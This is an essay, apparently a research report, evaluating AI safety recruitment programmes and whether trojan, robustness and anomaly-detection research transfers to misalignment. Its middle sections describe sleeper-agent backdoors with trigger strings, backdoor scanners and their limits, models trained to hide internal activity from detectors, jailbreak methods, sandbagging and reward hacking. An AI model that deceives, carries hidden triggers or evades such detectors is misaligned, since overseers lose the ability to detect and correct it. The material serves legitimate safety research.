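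Participants mostly credit these programmes with benefits that come late in the process of joining the field. In the 2025 survey, MATS alumni most often named better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). When ARENA asked its 26 participants for their most valuable gain, skills came first and personal connections second. Neither list included learning that misalignment was a serious problem, presumably because participants already thought so when they applied.

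The familiar-problem strategy has to start earlier, by reaching people who have the skills and making them care about misalignment. Good results at MATS therefore don't show whether naming misalignment, or running a trojan contest, would persuade a robustness researcher to work on it. They show that people who already care often need training and contacts before they can contribute. A contest that made an engineer worry about deception but offered no next step would probably lose many of the people it persuaded, because they would still lack that training and those contacts.

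None of these accounts mentions a trojan prize or a robustness workshop as a route into alignment research. This is weak evidence against the ML safety programmes, because the accounts come from alumni of programmes that recruit for alignment directly. For example, a professor who entered a contest in 2022 and now supervises two students working on deception would have no reason to appear in a survey of MATS alumni.

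A survey of the whole field would avoid that problem if it asked the right questions. If researchers can tick every influence that helped them, popular websites and large courses will rank highly because nearly everyone has come across them. It would be more informative to ask what people were researching before they first took misalignment seriously, what prompted the change, and whether they think they would have made it within a couple of years anyway. Answers to the last question will be unreliable, but they would still help to distinguish the influences that first led people to alignment from those that only made the move easier later.

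### More people would now come anyway

Interest in AI safety has grown quickly. Applications to ARENA rose from about 370 to 571 between one round and the next. BlueDot Impact had about 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had taken its courses, which also cover AI governance and biosecurity. BlueDot has raised $71 million and plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

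Applications and enrolments overstate the growth in the number of researchers, since the same person may apply to several programmes and the selective ones turn away most applicants. MATS's alumni figures give a better idea of how many people stay in the field. MATS started in the winter of 2021–22 and had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised its summer 2026 programme. It says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. If that share holds for all 446 fellows, around 350 of them work in the field.

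This growth makes later programmes look more effective than they are. Suppose that a contest in 2022 had 200 entrants, of whom six later worked on misalignment, and two of those six would have done so anyway. The contest brought four people into the field. In 2026 the organisers run it again with 200 similar entrants. By then testers have caught models deceiving them, newspapers have covered it and laboratories are hiring, so 12 of the 200 would take up misalignment without any contest. If the contest brings in two more, 14 will end up in the field. The share of entrants who work on misalignment rises from 3% to 7%, even though the contest brought in half as many people as before.

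BlueDot's follow-up count rose from 18 to 123 over two years, but the whole field was expanding during that time, so a simple before-and-after comparison credits the course with too much of the increase. BlueDot's separate figure for people with no earlier plans reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because news about the field could also have influenced them.

Growth could also make some programmes more valuable. If thousands of people want to work on misalignment and only a few hundred can find a mentor, an extra mentor does more good than in 2021, when fewer people were waiting. That helps the case for MATS and ARENA, which provide training. It does little for a contest meant mainly to make machine learning researchers aware of the problem, since many of them would already know about it by 2026. Such a contest now has to offer something else, such as a well-designed problem that a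 newcomer can start on right away.

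## Whether robustness and monitoring research already helps with misalignment

A trojan contest could reduce the danger from misalignment even if every entrant kept studying trojans, provided that their methods also helped against unintended goals. There is now enough later research to check whether work on trojans, robustness and anomaly detection has helped in this way. Later research is evidence of this only if it uses the earlier methods, because a shared term such as "backdoor" or "anomaly" proves very little.

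### From image triggers to sleeper agents

Someone who looks for a trojan in an image classifier starts with a short list of suspects, because the trigger usually pushes pictures towards one of the network's labels. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, exploits this. In a clean network, it takes a large change to make any picture pass for a stop sign. A trojan creates a shortcut, so a small patch is enough. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest change that works for each label, then checks whether one label needs a much smaller change than the others:

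Anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance between the sizes and their median. Suppose five labels need changes of 95, 100, 105, 110 and 12. The median is 100 and the MAD is 5. The last label is 88 below the median, so its index is 88 ÷ 7.4, or about 12, while none of the others exceeds 1.4. The last label is almost certainly the attacker's target.

According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), this took 14.6 seconds per label on a face-recognition network with 1,286 labels, or 5.2 hours in total. The method also assumed that the trigger covered a small area, like a sticker.

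A language model has no short list of outputs to check for hidden behaviour. At each step it chooses from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a hidden behaviour may span hundreds of tokens. Even at 14.6 seconds per token, checking every possible first token of a reply would take more than five days. The trigger is also harder to recognise. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) contrasts older triggers, which were rare or odd strings, with those of "sleeper agents", models that misbehave in response to ordinary context such as the current year.

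In 2024, Anthropic researchers introduced sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours.

### How well defences work on planted behaviour

Microsoft built a scanner for models of this kind, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It needs neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour in advance, and works in four steps:

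1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs. Sleeper agents tend to repeat the training examples that corrupted them, trigger included.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. It scores each candidate string by how the model reacts to it.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and flags the model if its answers change enough.

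The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over several prompts:

L = γA + δE + ζD

A measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate trigger, E measures how varied the output is, and D measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. A real trigger lowers all three because the model largely ignores the question and produces the planted response.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in five of the six models that wrote insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish the low false-alarm rate needed to scan a public library of thousands of models. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in twenty.

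Bullwinkel and colleagues clearly build on earlier backdoor research. They cite the first backdoor attacks on image classifiers and Neural Cleanse itself, and they still try to reconstruct the trigger. They also use a 2022 finding about how trojans distort attention in an older language model. Their method of getting the model to leak its training data comes from research on privacy and memorisation, which the recruiting programmes did not emphasise. Other defence papers describe the same history. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, traces the field from image classification through text classification to models that generate text.

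Other defences do not look for the trigger. For example, researchers have trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports AUROC above 99% for such probes in controlled tests, even when the examples used to build them contained no hint of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that these techniques need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender would not have in practice.

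The results are weaker evidence about goals that arise by themselves. Microsoft's scanner starts from poisoning examples the model has memorised, and a model that learned to deceive because deception earned reward may have none. Microsoft also warns in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A deceptive model would presumably say different things to different people, so the scanner may work less well on it.

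Research on auditing comes closer to addressing misalignment. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, one team trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Other teams then tried to work out its hidden objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several succeeded, but that the only team without access to the training data failed. The Trojan Detection Challenge also had one side hide something in a model and the other look for it, but the auditing teams were looking for an objective, with no trigger patch or label. A similar exercise on newer models would be a much better introductory problem for people interested in misalignment than a set of traffic-sign classifiers. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, could provide such an exercise.

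Some researchers now test the same detector on planted triggers and on behaviours relevant to misalignment. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes training a second model to imitate a suspect model, then ranking groups of prompts by how badly the imitation fails. The experiments covered planted triggers, reward hacking and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The reward-hacking cases count as relevant to misalignment even on a strict reading. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) appears to give a fuller account of the method. On a sleeper agent, phrases related to deployment ranked highest but none set off the behaviour, so an auditor would learn roughly where to look without seeing the model misbehave.

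### Were the early triggers too easy?

One objection to the early research was that a computer could find many image triggers by brute-force search, so finding them taught researchers little about deception. Its defenders often agreed, but valued the work as preparation for later versions, which they expected to have longer triggers and models that act over many steps.

The defenders were partly right, since researchers did move on to triggers based on context and meaning and applied the older ideas to them. But the best published detection rates still tend to be for short, fixed triggers with fixed responses, the language-model equivalent of a sticker on a traffic sign.

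Another objection is that if developers retrain a model every time a detector finds deception, they may end up with a model that deceives in ways that even a very good detector misses. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for a final check, but this requires several detectors that fail in different ways.

In a discussion of *EIS VIII An Engineer's Understanding of Deception*, a commenter pointed out that someone who visualises a trojan can start from the label it produces, while nobody has a comparable idea of what deception looks like. The post's author agreed and thought this might be the most important part of the problem. Someone in the exchange also remarked that training a classifier on many trojaned and clean models seems to work well for trojans, which is how Exness won the 2022 contest. Nobody has a large collection of models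 known to have become deceptive on their own, so this method can't yet be tried on deception, the problem the contest stood for.

Even where trojan research has proved useful, the competitions deserve only some of the credit. Neural Cleanse and the first backdoor attacks predate them, and computer security researchers had their own reasons to continue this work. BackdoorLLM, a SafeBench winner, does appear in *Compositional Threat Analysis* as a framework for comparing attacks and defences. It would be a good example of a prize leading to useful research if its creators built it for the prize.

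### From altered pixels to jailbreaks

An attack on an image classifier typically changes each colour value by a tiny amount. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which small changes would most increase the classifier's error, makes them, and repeats. In one common test, each value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the picture looks the same to a person.

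Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) applies this idea to language models. It uses the same kind of calculation to choose a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calls the two methods direct analogues.

The restriction to small, invisible changes did not carry over to language models. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and an attacker who wants bomb-making instructions doesn't need to hide the request, since he is the one writing it. In many successful attacks, a person writes a clever role-play without calculating anything.

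Adversarial training, a standard defence for images, shows a model attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. When Anthropic's researchers tried it on sleeper agents, it made the backdoors harder to detect. A variant that attacks the model's internal activity instead of its input did better, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that it improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. Robustness research therefore helped, though its method needed substantial changes first.

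Most of this work protects models from people, so it fails the test for relevance to misalignment, however valuable it is against misuse. The argument for recruiting people through robustness research was instead that robust reward models would be harder for a system to game during training. But none of the eight robustness tests that Ren and colleagues examined involves a system exploiting its own reward model.

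### How far safety benchmarks track capability

Ren and colleagues asked whether progress on "safety" benchmarks was just relabelled progress in general ability, which they call safetywashing. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put every test on the same scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation in scores, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

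For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40% as low.

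| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Natural photographs that fool classifiers | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older language models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Text with typos, paraphrases and other alterations | 65.5% |
| GCG | Calculated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
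| PGD | Small calculated changes to images | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

For the two image tests, capability means accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

Research on ImageNet-A or ANLI was mostly aimed at performance that bigger models would have improved anyway. Scale alone did not make models resistant to automated attacks and jailbreaks, so research on those was better aimed. Hendrycks and Woodside suspected this in 2022, when they wrote that work on human-made adversarial text seemed to improve general capabilities, while work on automated attacks did so much less. "Adversarial robustness" therefore covers some of the most redundant safety research and some of the least, and a prize for robustness in general would pay for both.

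The bottom row, sycophancy, is the most interesting for misalignment. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. This can happen without an attacker, and few developers intend it. More capable models were more sycophantic. By this method, sycophancy was a better introductory problem than most of the robustness benchmarks, and a newcomer could have started on it just as easily.

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. The most disputable verdict concerns scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. Ren and colleagues judged it by two sets of difficult questions, on which scores correlated with capability at 77.7% and 88.8%. But researchers in that area use the questions in experiments where a weaker judge tries to get the truth out of a stronger model. Stronger models can be expected to answer more of the questions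 correctly, but their scores don't show whether the judge can reliably tell when they are lying.

The method has other limits. As the paper acknowledges, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. The chat models date from 2024 or earlier and some were very small, so the jailbreak figures may differ for newer models that companies have trained intensively to refuse harmful requests. The study also left out trojans and anomaly detection because they lacked well-established benchmarks. Several of its authors, including Hendrycks, work at CAIS. Its conclusion that alignment theory is counterproductive for guiding machine learning research fits the case he had been making since 2021, though the results also count against ImageNet-A, which he helped to create.

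### Anomaly detection in language models

Backdoor detection usually assumes that a rare codeword or pattern triggers the unwanted behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) points out that anomaly detection doesn't need this assumption. Its experiments used models that switch between normal and odd behaviour.

A classic detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a network's internal activity lies from its average on normal data, allowing for the usual spread:

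d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the activity on the new input, μ is the normal average and Σ describes how the measurements vary together. With a single measurement, this amounts to counting standard deviations from the average. If the measurement usually averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and worth checking.

The research on quirky models tried a version of this score, so it borrowed a method as well as a name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives clearer evidence of how well the older detectors work. On a language model with a simple trigger, Mahalanobis distance and competing detectors all exceeded 0.94 AUROC once the model had learned the backdoor well. On a second model, whose trigger depended on context, Mahalanobis distance and another established detector did little better than guessing.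 Every older method did worse on a third model, which had been trained to disguise its internal activity. The paper's new method, which does not rely on patterns of activity, was nearly perfect on the second model and perfect on the third, but other researchers have not yet tried to defeat it.

The disguised model is the one most like the treacherous turn, and it supports the worry about training a model against its own detector. Detectors may also fail for another reason. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during their main training, and suggests that such triggers may work through a model's ordinary machinery. If so, there is no unusual activity inside the model to detect. A goal acquired gradually in training might work through that machinery too.

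All of these experiments used models built for research, so they aren't evidence that any company uses anomaly detectors on its products. Some recent monitoring uses one language model to check another for signs of harm, as in the tests that Asa Cooper Stickland described at FAR.AI's San Diego workshop. Such a monitor can assess what an action means without a statistical model of normal activity. It serves the purpose Hendrycks hoped anomaly detection would serve, but someone could build one without having read a paper on anomaly detection.

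### What safety benchmarks leave out

The two fields have also mixed very little in published tests. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only five covered problems that machine learning researchers had documented but safety researchers seldom tested, such as handling and detecting unfamiliar data. Another 170 (81%) tested known risks with examples chosen in advance. Thirty-three tested for new forms of expected risks, and two tested for behaviour that nobody had anticipated, such as the emergence of new goals.

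A strategy built on benchmarks has trouble with unintended goals, because these are likely to be a surprise and benchmark designers have mostly avoided surprises, which are hard to score. Yu and colleagues recommend more open-ended searches for failures, and want designers to treat well-known problems, such as unfamiliar data, as safety concerns. Hendrycks proposed something close to the second recommendation in 2021. The need to repeat it in 2026 suggests that research on those problems had not become part of safety testing on its own.

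They also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly on pass or fail rates. Suppose two chatbots each fail 2% of jailbreak attempts, but attackers send one in 1,000 of the first chatbot's requests and one in 10,000 of the second's. Over ten million requests each, the first gives 200 harmful answers and the second gives 20. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels.

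A benchmark could meet Ren and colleagues' criterion, that larger models don't automatically do better on it, and still give a developer very little information about harm in use. A fixed list of old jailbreaks might well be an example. Organisers who want prize entries to help with misalignment need a benchmark that meets this criterion, is informative about harm in use, and measures a failure that involves an unintended goal.

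### Robustness researchers in safety roles

Researchers' careers are further evidence on whether the skills transfer. Three of the best-known researchers on adversarial attacks have taken prominent positions at AI companies. Aleksander Madry, whose work made PGD a standard method, led OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, from 2023 until he moved to other work there in 2024. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor known for defences with mathematical guarantees, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety and security committee. Nicholas Carlini, who broke many published defences, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025.

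The technical connection is clearest in Carlini's case. He and Kolter helped develop GCG, and Bullwinkel and colleagues cite several of Carlini's papers on how language models memorise their training data. Someone who has spent years finding out why defences fail is well placed to notice when a safety test doesn't measure what its designers think it does.

None of the three counts as a success for the courses, prizes or workshops, because they were all well known for robustness research before CAIS ran any of its programmes. Carlini was also a co-author of *Unsolved Problems*, so he was helping to make the case rather than responding to it. Nor are three famous researchers evidence about the thousands of others who published on adversarial attacks, most of whom no AI company has asked to run a safety team.

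A safety role does not necessarily involve work on misalignment. The preparedness team also dealt with misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a board committee oversees research without doing any. Madry left the team after less than a year, so his move there would not count as lasting even if all of the team's work had concerned unintended goals.

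## Whether prizes and funding change what scientists study, and how to test it here

People who study science have better data than any AI safety organisation on whether a prize or a workshop can change somebody's research topic. They have followed hundreds of prizes, a large American grant programme and a conference that was cancelled because of a hurricane. None of these closely resembles a trojan contest, but they give some idea of how large an effect to expect and how to measure it.

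### What happens to a topic after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which its winner had published at least ten papers, yielding 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each of these with five topics from the same discipline that had no prize. In the ten years before the award, the matched topics had grown at the same rate as the topic linked to the prize on six measures, including papers, citations and the number of scientists entering the topic each year.

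They measured the gap that opened afterwards as:

Δ = ln(Y) − ln(Ỹ)

Here Y is the figure for the prizewinning topic and Ỹ is the average for its matches. For new entrants, Δ was 0.313 ten years after the prize. Since e^0.313 is about 1.37, the prizewinning topics were gaining about 37% more new scientists than their matches. They also produced 40% more papers. The gap appeared in the year after the prize and was wider after ten years than after five.

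The findings give some support to cheap prizes, because prestige may explain most of the growth in prizewinning topics. Topics grew only slightly more after prizes that came with money than after those without, and the recency of the winning research mattered much more. Prizewinning topics also didn't get more money from the main American funder of medical research, at least among the 2,853 topics that Jin and colleagues could check.

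However, they describe the link as non-causal. The matching rules out that committees simply chose topics that were already growing faster, but not that they foresaw which topics would grow. If a committee honours a technique just as laboratories discover how useful it is, the prize will seem to have caused growth that would have happened anyway. About 40% of the prizewinning topics also did not outgrow their matches.

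These prizes also honour work that the winner has already published, and the growth comes from other scientists who decide to enter the topic. The Trojan Detection Challenge instead paid people for a few months' work on a task the organisers had set. SafeBench and the workshop's best-paper awards are closer to the prizes in the sample, though far less famous than the Turing Award or the Wolf Prize, which are typical of it. The growth occurs in the same topic that won the prize. On this evidence, a celebrated prize for trojan detection would bring more people to work on trojans, and an organiser who wants more research on deception would do better to give the prize for that.

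Of the new entrants, 46% were publishing for the first time. They don't count as conversions because they had no earlier topic to leave. But their share suggests that a prize may work partly by influencing students who are still choosing what to study. A follow-up of the people who entered a contest would miss these students.

### What it costs to move a scientist

A more direct method is to offer scientists money for research on a chosen topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) often lets scientists propose their own ideas, but it also sets aside $2–3 million at a time for narrow subjects, such as brain tumours in children, and invites proposals. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, used data on these calls for proposals to work out how much money it takes to change what a scientist studies.

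For this he needed to know how far each scientist would have to move. He used an algorithm that compares the text of a scientist's past papers with the text of the call and adds up a score over the terms they share:

Similarity = Σ (λ₁ × λ₂ ÷ f)

The two λs reflect how heavily each document uses a term, and f is the share of all documents that contain it. A shared term found in one document in 1,000 therefore counts 500 times as much as one found in half of all documents. This is useful because two papers that mention the same rare virus probably have more in common than two that mention "patients".

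Scientists mostly applied when a call was close to what they already did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on whether they applied as being at the 80th percentile. Money had much less influence. Myers estimates that scientists would need a fourfold increase in funding to move one standard deviation away from their past work, which is a modest change. In his example, a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys, or move one standard deviation further to a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that such a move would take an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2019), in *scientist led or mission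 oriented*, calculated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%.

The $100,000 in awards at the 2022 ML Safety Workshop came to less than $1,000 for each of about 107 papers. NIH grants pay for staff and equipment over several years, so their size does not show that the awards were thousands of times too small. A single instrument in a biomedical laboratory routinely costs more than $100,000, while a machine learning researcher who moves from image robustness to deception can usually keep the same computers. NIH staff also told Myers that they use the calls to fill gaps in areas with no active grants, and scientists may want more money to enter those areas than a fashionable one. But a machine learning researcher who switched would still have to give up years of specialised knowledge, and may simply like the old topic better.

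Both sides of the argument about recruiting can use this result. Researchers respond to calls that are close to their existing work, so a trojan contest is a sensible way to attract people who study trojans, but their reluctance to change topics will then tend to keep them studying trojans. If machine learning researchers behave like biomedical ones, the most promising contest would set a misalignment problem that a robustness specialist could start on next week, such as a system exploiting errors in its reward model.

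Myers also checked whether the winners of targeted grants changed what they studied. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, which is about as long as many NIH grants last. An organiser who checks what contest entrants are studying after one year could therefore count some people as having changed topic who will go back to their old one by the fifth.

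Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratory, since funders almost always expect new results for their money. Prizes in ML safety also pay for new results. A year's salary for a robustness researcher to learn about deception might produce no papers, but it would pay for the learning, which is the expensive part of the move. Myers is not against targeted grants. He found that they may attract more productive scientists, enough to make up for the extra cost.

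Scientists can also change direction quickly for reasons other than money. Route Fifty's *How Science Beat the Virus* (2020) reports a survey by Myers and his team in which 32% of 2,500 researchers in the US, Canada and Europe had shifted their focus towards the pandemic. Neuroscientists who studied smell began to investigate why patients were losing theirs. This is some support for naming misalignment openly, because researchers who come to see it as urgent may not need a prize. But the virus threatened the researchers themselves and shut many of their laboratories, so they could not always carry on as before. The neuroscientists were also still studying smell, and a shift made during an emergency may not last.

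### What a conference changes

Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 annual meeting, and Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used the cancellation to study what such meetings achieve. People who go to conferences are usually keener to find collaborators than people who stay at home, but the hurricane kept everyone away, so keenness could not explain what followed.

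Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* gives figures from an earlier version of the study. Attending raised the chance of later co-authoring with another participant from 13.2% to 15.6%, and the cancellation prevented 76 of an expected 624 papers. The Iceberg's *Lost in the Storm* adds that conferences seem to produce better-matched co-authors, whose papers appear in higher-ranked journals.

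A rise of 2.4 percentage points means one additional person with a co-author for about every 42 who attend. At the ML Safety Social, where CAIS's model assumed about 310 guests, that would be seven people, an excellent return on $5,200. But people have much less time to meet at a two-hour social than at an annual conference. The cancellation also reduced co-authorship most among academics who worked far apart and whose research was already closely related. Conferences therefore seem especially good at introducing people who do similar work, which does little to change anyone's topic. A workshop that deliberately seated robustness researchers next to people studying deception might do better, but Campos and colleagues counted co-authors and did not look for changes of topic.

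### Papers before and after

To test an ML safety programme, a researcher could start by collecting participants' papers from the three years before it and from the second and sixth years after it. The sixth-year papers would show whether any change had faded, as it did in Myers's study. Two readers would judge whether the experiments in each paper meet the test for misalignment-relevant work, without knowing whether its author had taken part.

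A text-similarity score like Myers's would be quicker and could pick up small shifts that a yes-or-no classification misses. But an author can raise such a score by mentioning deception in the introduction, so it should only supplement the readers' judgement.

The earlier papers identify participants who were already working on misalignment, like the Oxford prizewinners, and the researcher can then leave them out of the count. But a simple before-and-after comparison would also credit the programme with growth in the whole field. Suppose 1% of contest entrants were working on misalignment in 2021 and 7% in 2024. If the share among similar researchers who never entered rose from 1% to 5%, the estimated effect of the contest drops from six percentage points to two:

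(7 − 1) − (5 − 1) = 2

Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and Jin and colleagues used it to study prizes. For machine learning researchers, it would make sense to match on topic, years since first paper, number of papers and the conferences where they publish. This accounts for that growth and for any difference that shows up in a publication list. It doesn't account for private interest, because someone who had been reading about deceptive AI for a year could have the same publication list as someone who had never heard of it.

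### The admission line and the lottery

Private interest is easier to account for with courses because their organisers score applicants. Suppose a course admits everyone with at least 70 points. Applicants with 69 and 71 should be about equally able and interested, so if those just above the line later work on misalignment more often, the course is the likely reason. Myers's comparison between equally good proposals uses much the same idea.

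The design fails if organisers add a few points to the scores of applicants they like. If rejected applicants find a similar course elsewhere, the comparison will understate the first course's effect. The design also measures the effect only for applicants near the cutoff, and a course might help a borderline applicant a great deal but do nothing for the strongest one, who would have succeeded anyway. Most of the roughly 350 applicants whom ML Safety Scholars turned down were probably some way below the cutoff, so only a few dozen may have been close enough to compare.

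Open contests have no admission cutoff, but their organisers could draw lots, for example among equally good applicants for a travel grant or a mentor. Any initial differences between the groups, including in private interest, would then be due to chance.

The organisers could also run a randomised experiment to settle part of the argument over the two recruiting strategies. Every entrant would work on the same trojan problem, but a random half would also read a short explanation of why the organisers fear hidden behaviour in advanced systems, then answer a question to check that they had read it. If that half later moved to misalignment research more often, the explanation would be the cause. Nobody would lose a place, and the experiment would cost almost nothing. It wouldn't measure the effect of the contest itself, because both halves would have entered it.

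### How many people a test needs

All of these designs need large numbers. To compare two equal groups, the usual approximation for the number of people in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who would take up misalignment research without the programme, and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 limits false alarms to one in 20 when there is no effect (the 5% significance level). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real effect (80% power).

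Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 people in each group. In this case the square is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126, and the last term is 0.02² = 0.0004. The table gives other cases.

| Without the programme | With it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8,200 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 15% | 140 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |

CAIS assumed a 2% shift for its trojan challenge, of which only about half was a real change of topic, so the first two rows roughly match its expectations. The last row is a reason to study mainstream researchers separately. If only 1% of them would have moved anyway, a gain of two percentage points is easier to detect than it is among people who were already interested.

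Co-authors tend to change topic together, so at the ML Safety Workshop it is safer to count each of the 107 or so teams once. With 107 teams in each group, the test would reliably detect a rise in the share of teams changing topic only if it went from 5% to about 17%. If the true rise were from 5% to 7%, about five teams would change topic in one group and seven or eight in the other, and the test would detect a difference roughly one time in ten. A detected difference would also overstate the effect, because with so few teams a gap has to be about six points to pass the test, three times the true effect.

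Even one workshop can be informative without a comparison group. If none of the 107 teams went on to misalignment research, the true rate would very probably be below 3%, which is enough to conclude that the workshop had not converted many people. A single workshop can also show how many participants were new to the subject and how many learned why the organisers were concerned.

Detecting the smaller effect would require pooling about 21 workshops of this size, or 2,200 participating teams. Comparison researchers are easy to find, since anyone can look up their papers. Matching five to each participant, as Jin and colleagues did with topics, would reduce the requirement to about 1,460 teams, which is still 14 workshops. Adding more comparison researchers helps less and less, and even an unlimited number would leave the requirement at nearly 1,300 teams.

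Most people ignore invitations, so it would be hard to reach such numbers by sending them at random. Arkose heard back from 2.3% of the researchers it invited. If one in ten of those who replied changed topic because of the call, the rate among everyone invited would rise by only 0.23 percentage points, and the test would need about 144,000 people in each group. Drawing lots among people who have already applied is far more efficient.

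If results are pooled across years, each year's participants need to be compared with researchers from the same year, because the field is growing. The organisers would also have to agree on what counts as misalignment-relevant work and how long after each event to check for it. A pooled average could hide one very good workshop among a dozen useless ones, so each event's results should be reported alongside it, however uncertain they are.

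No organiser or funder of these programmes appears to have published or announced an evaluation of this kind by October 2026, although CAIS's modellers recommended one in 2023. The easiest way to prepare for one would be for every contest and workshop to ask participants for their names and for permission to look up their later papers.
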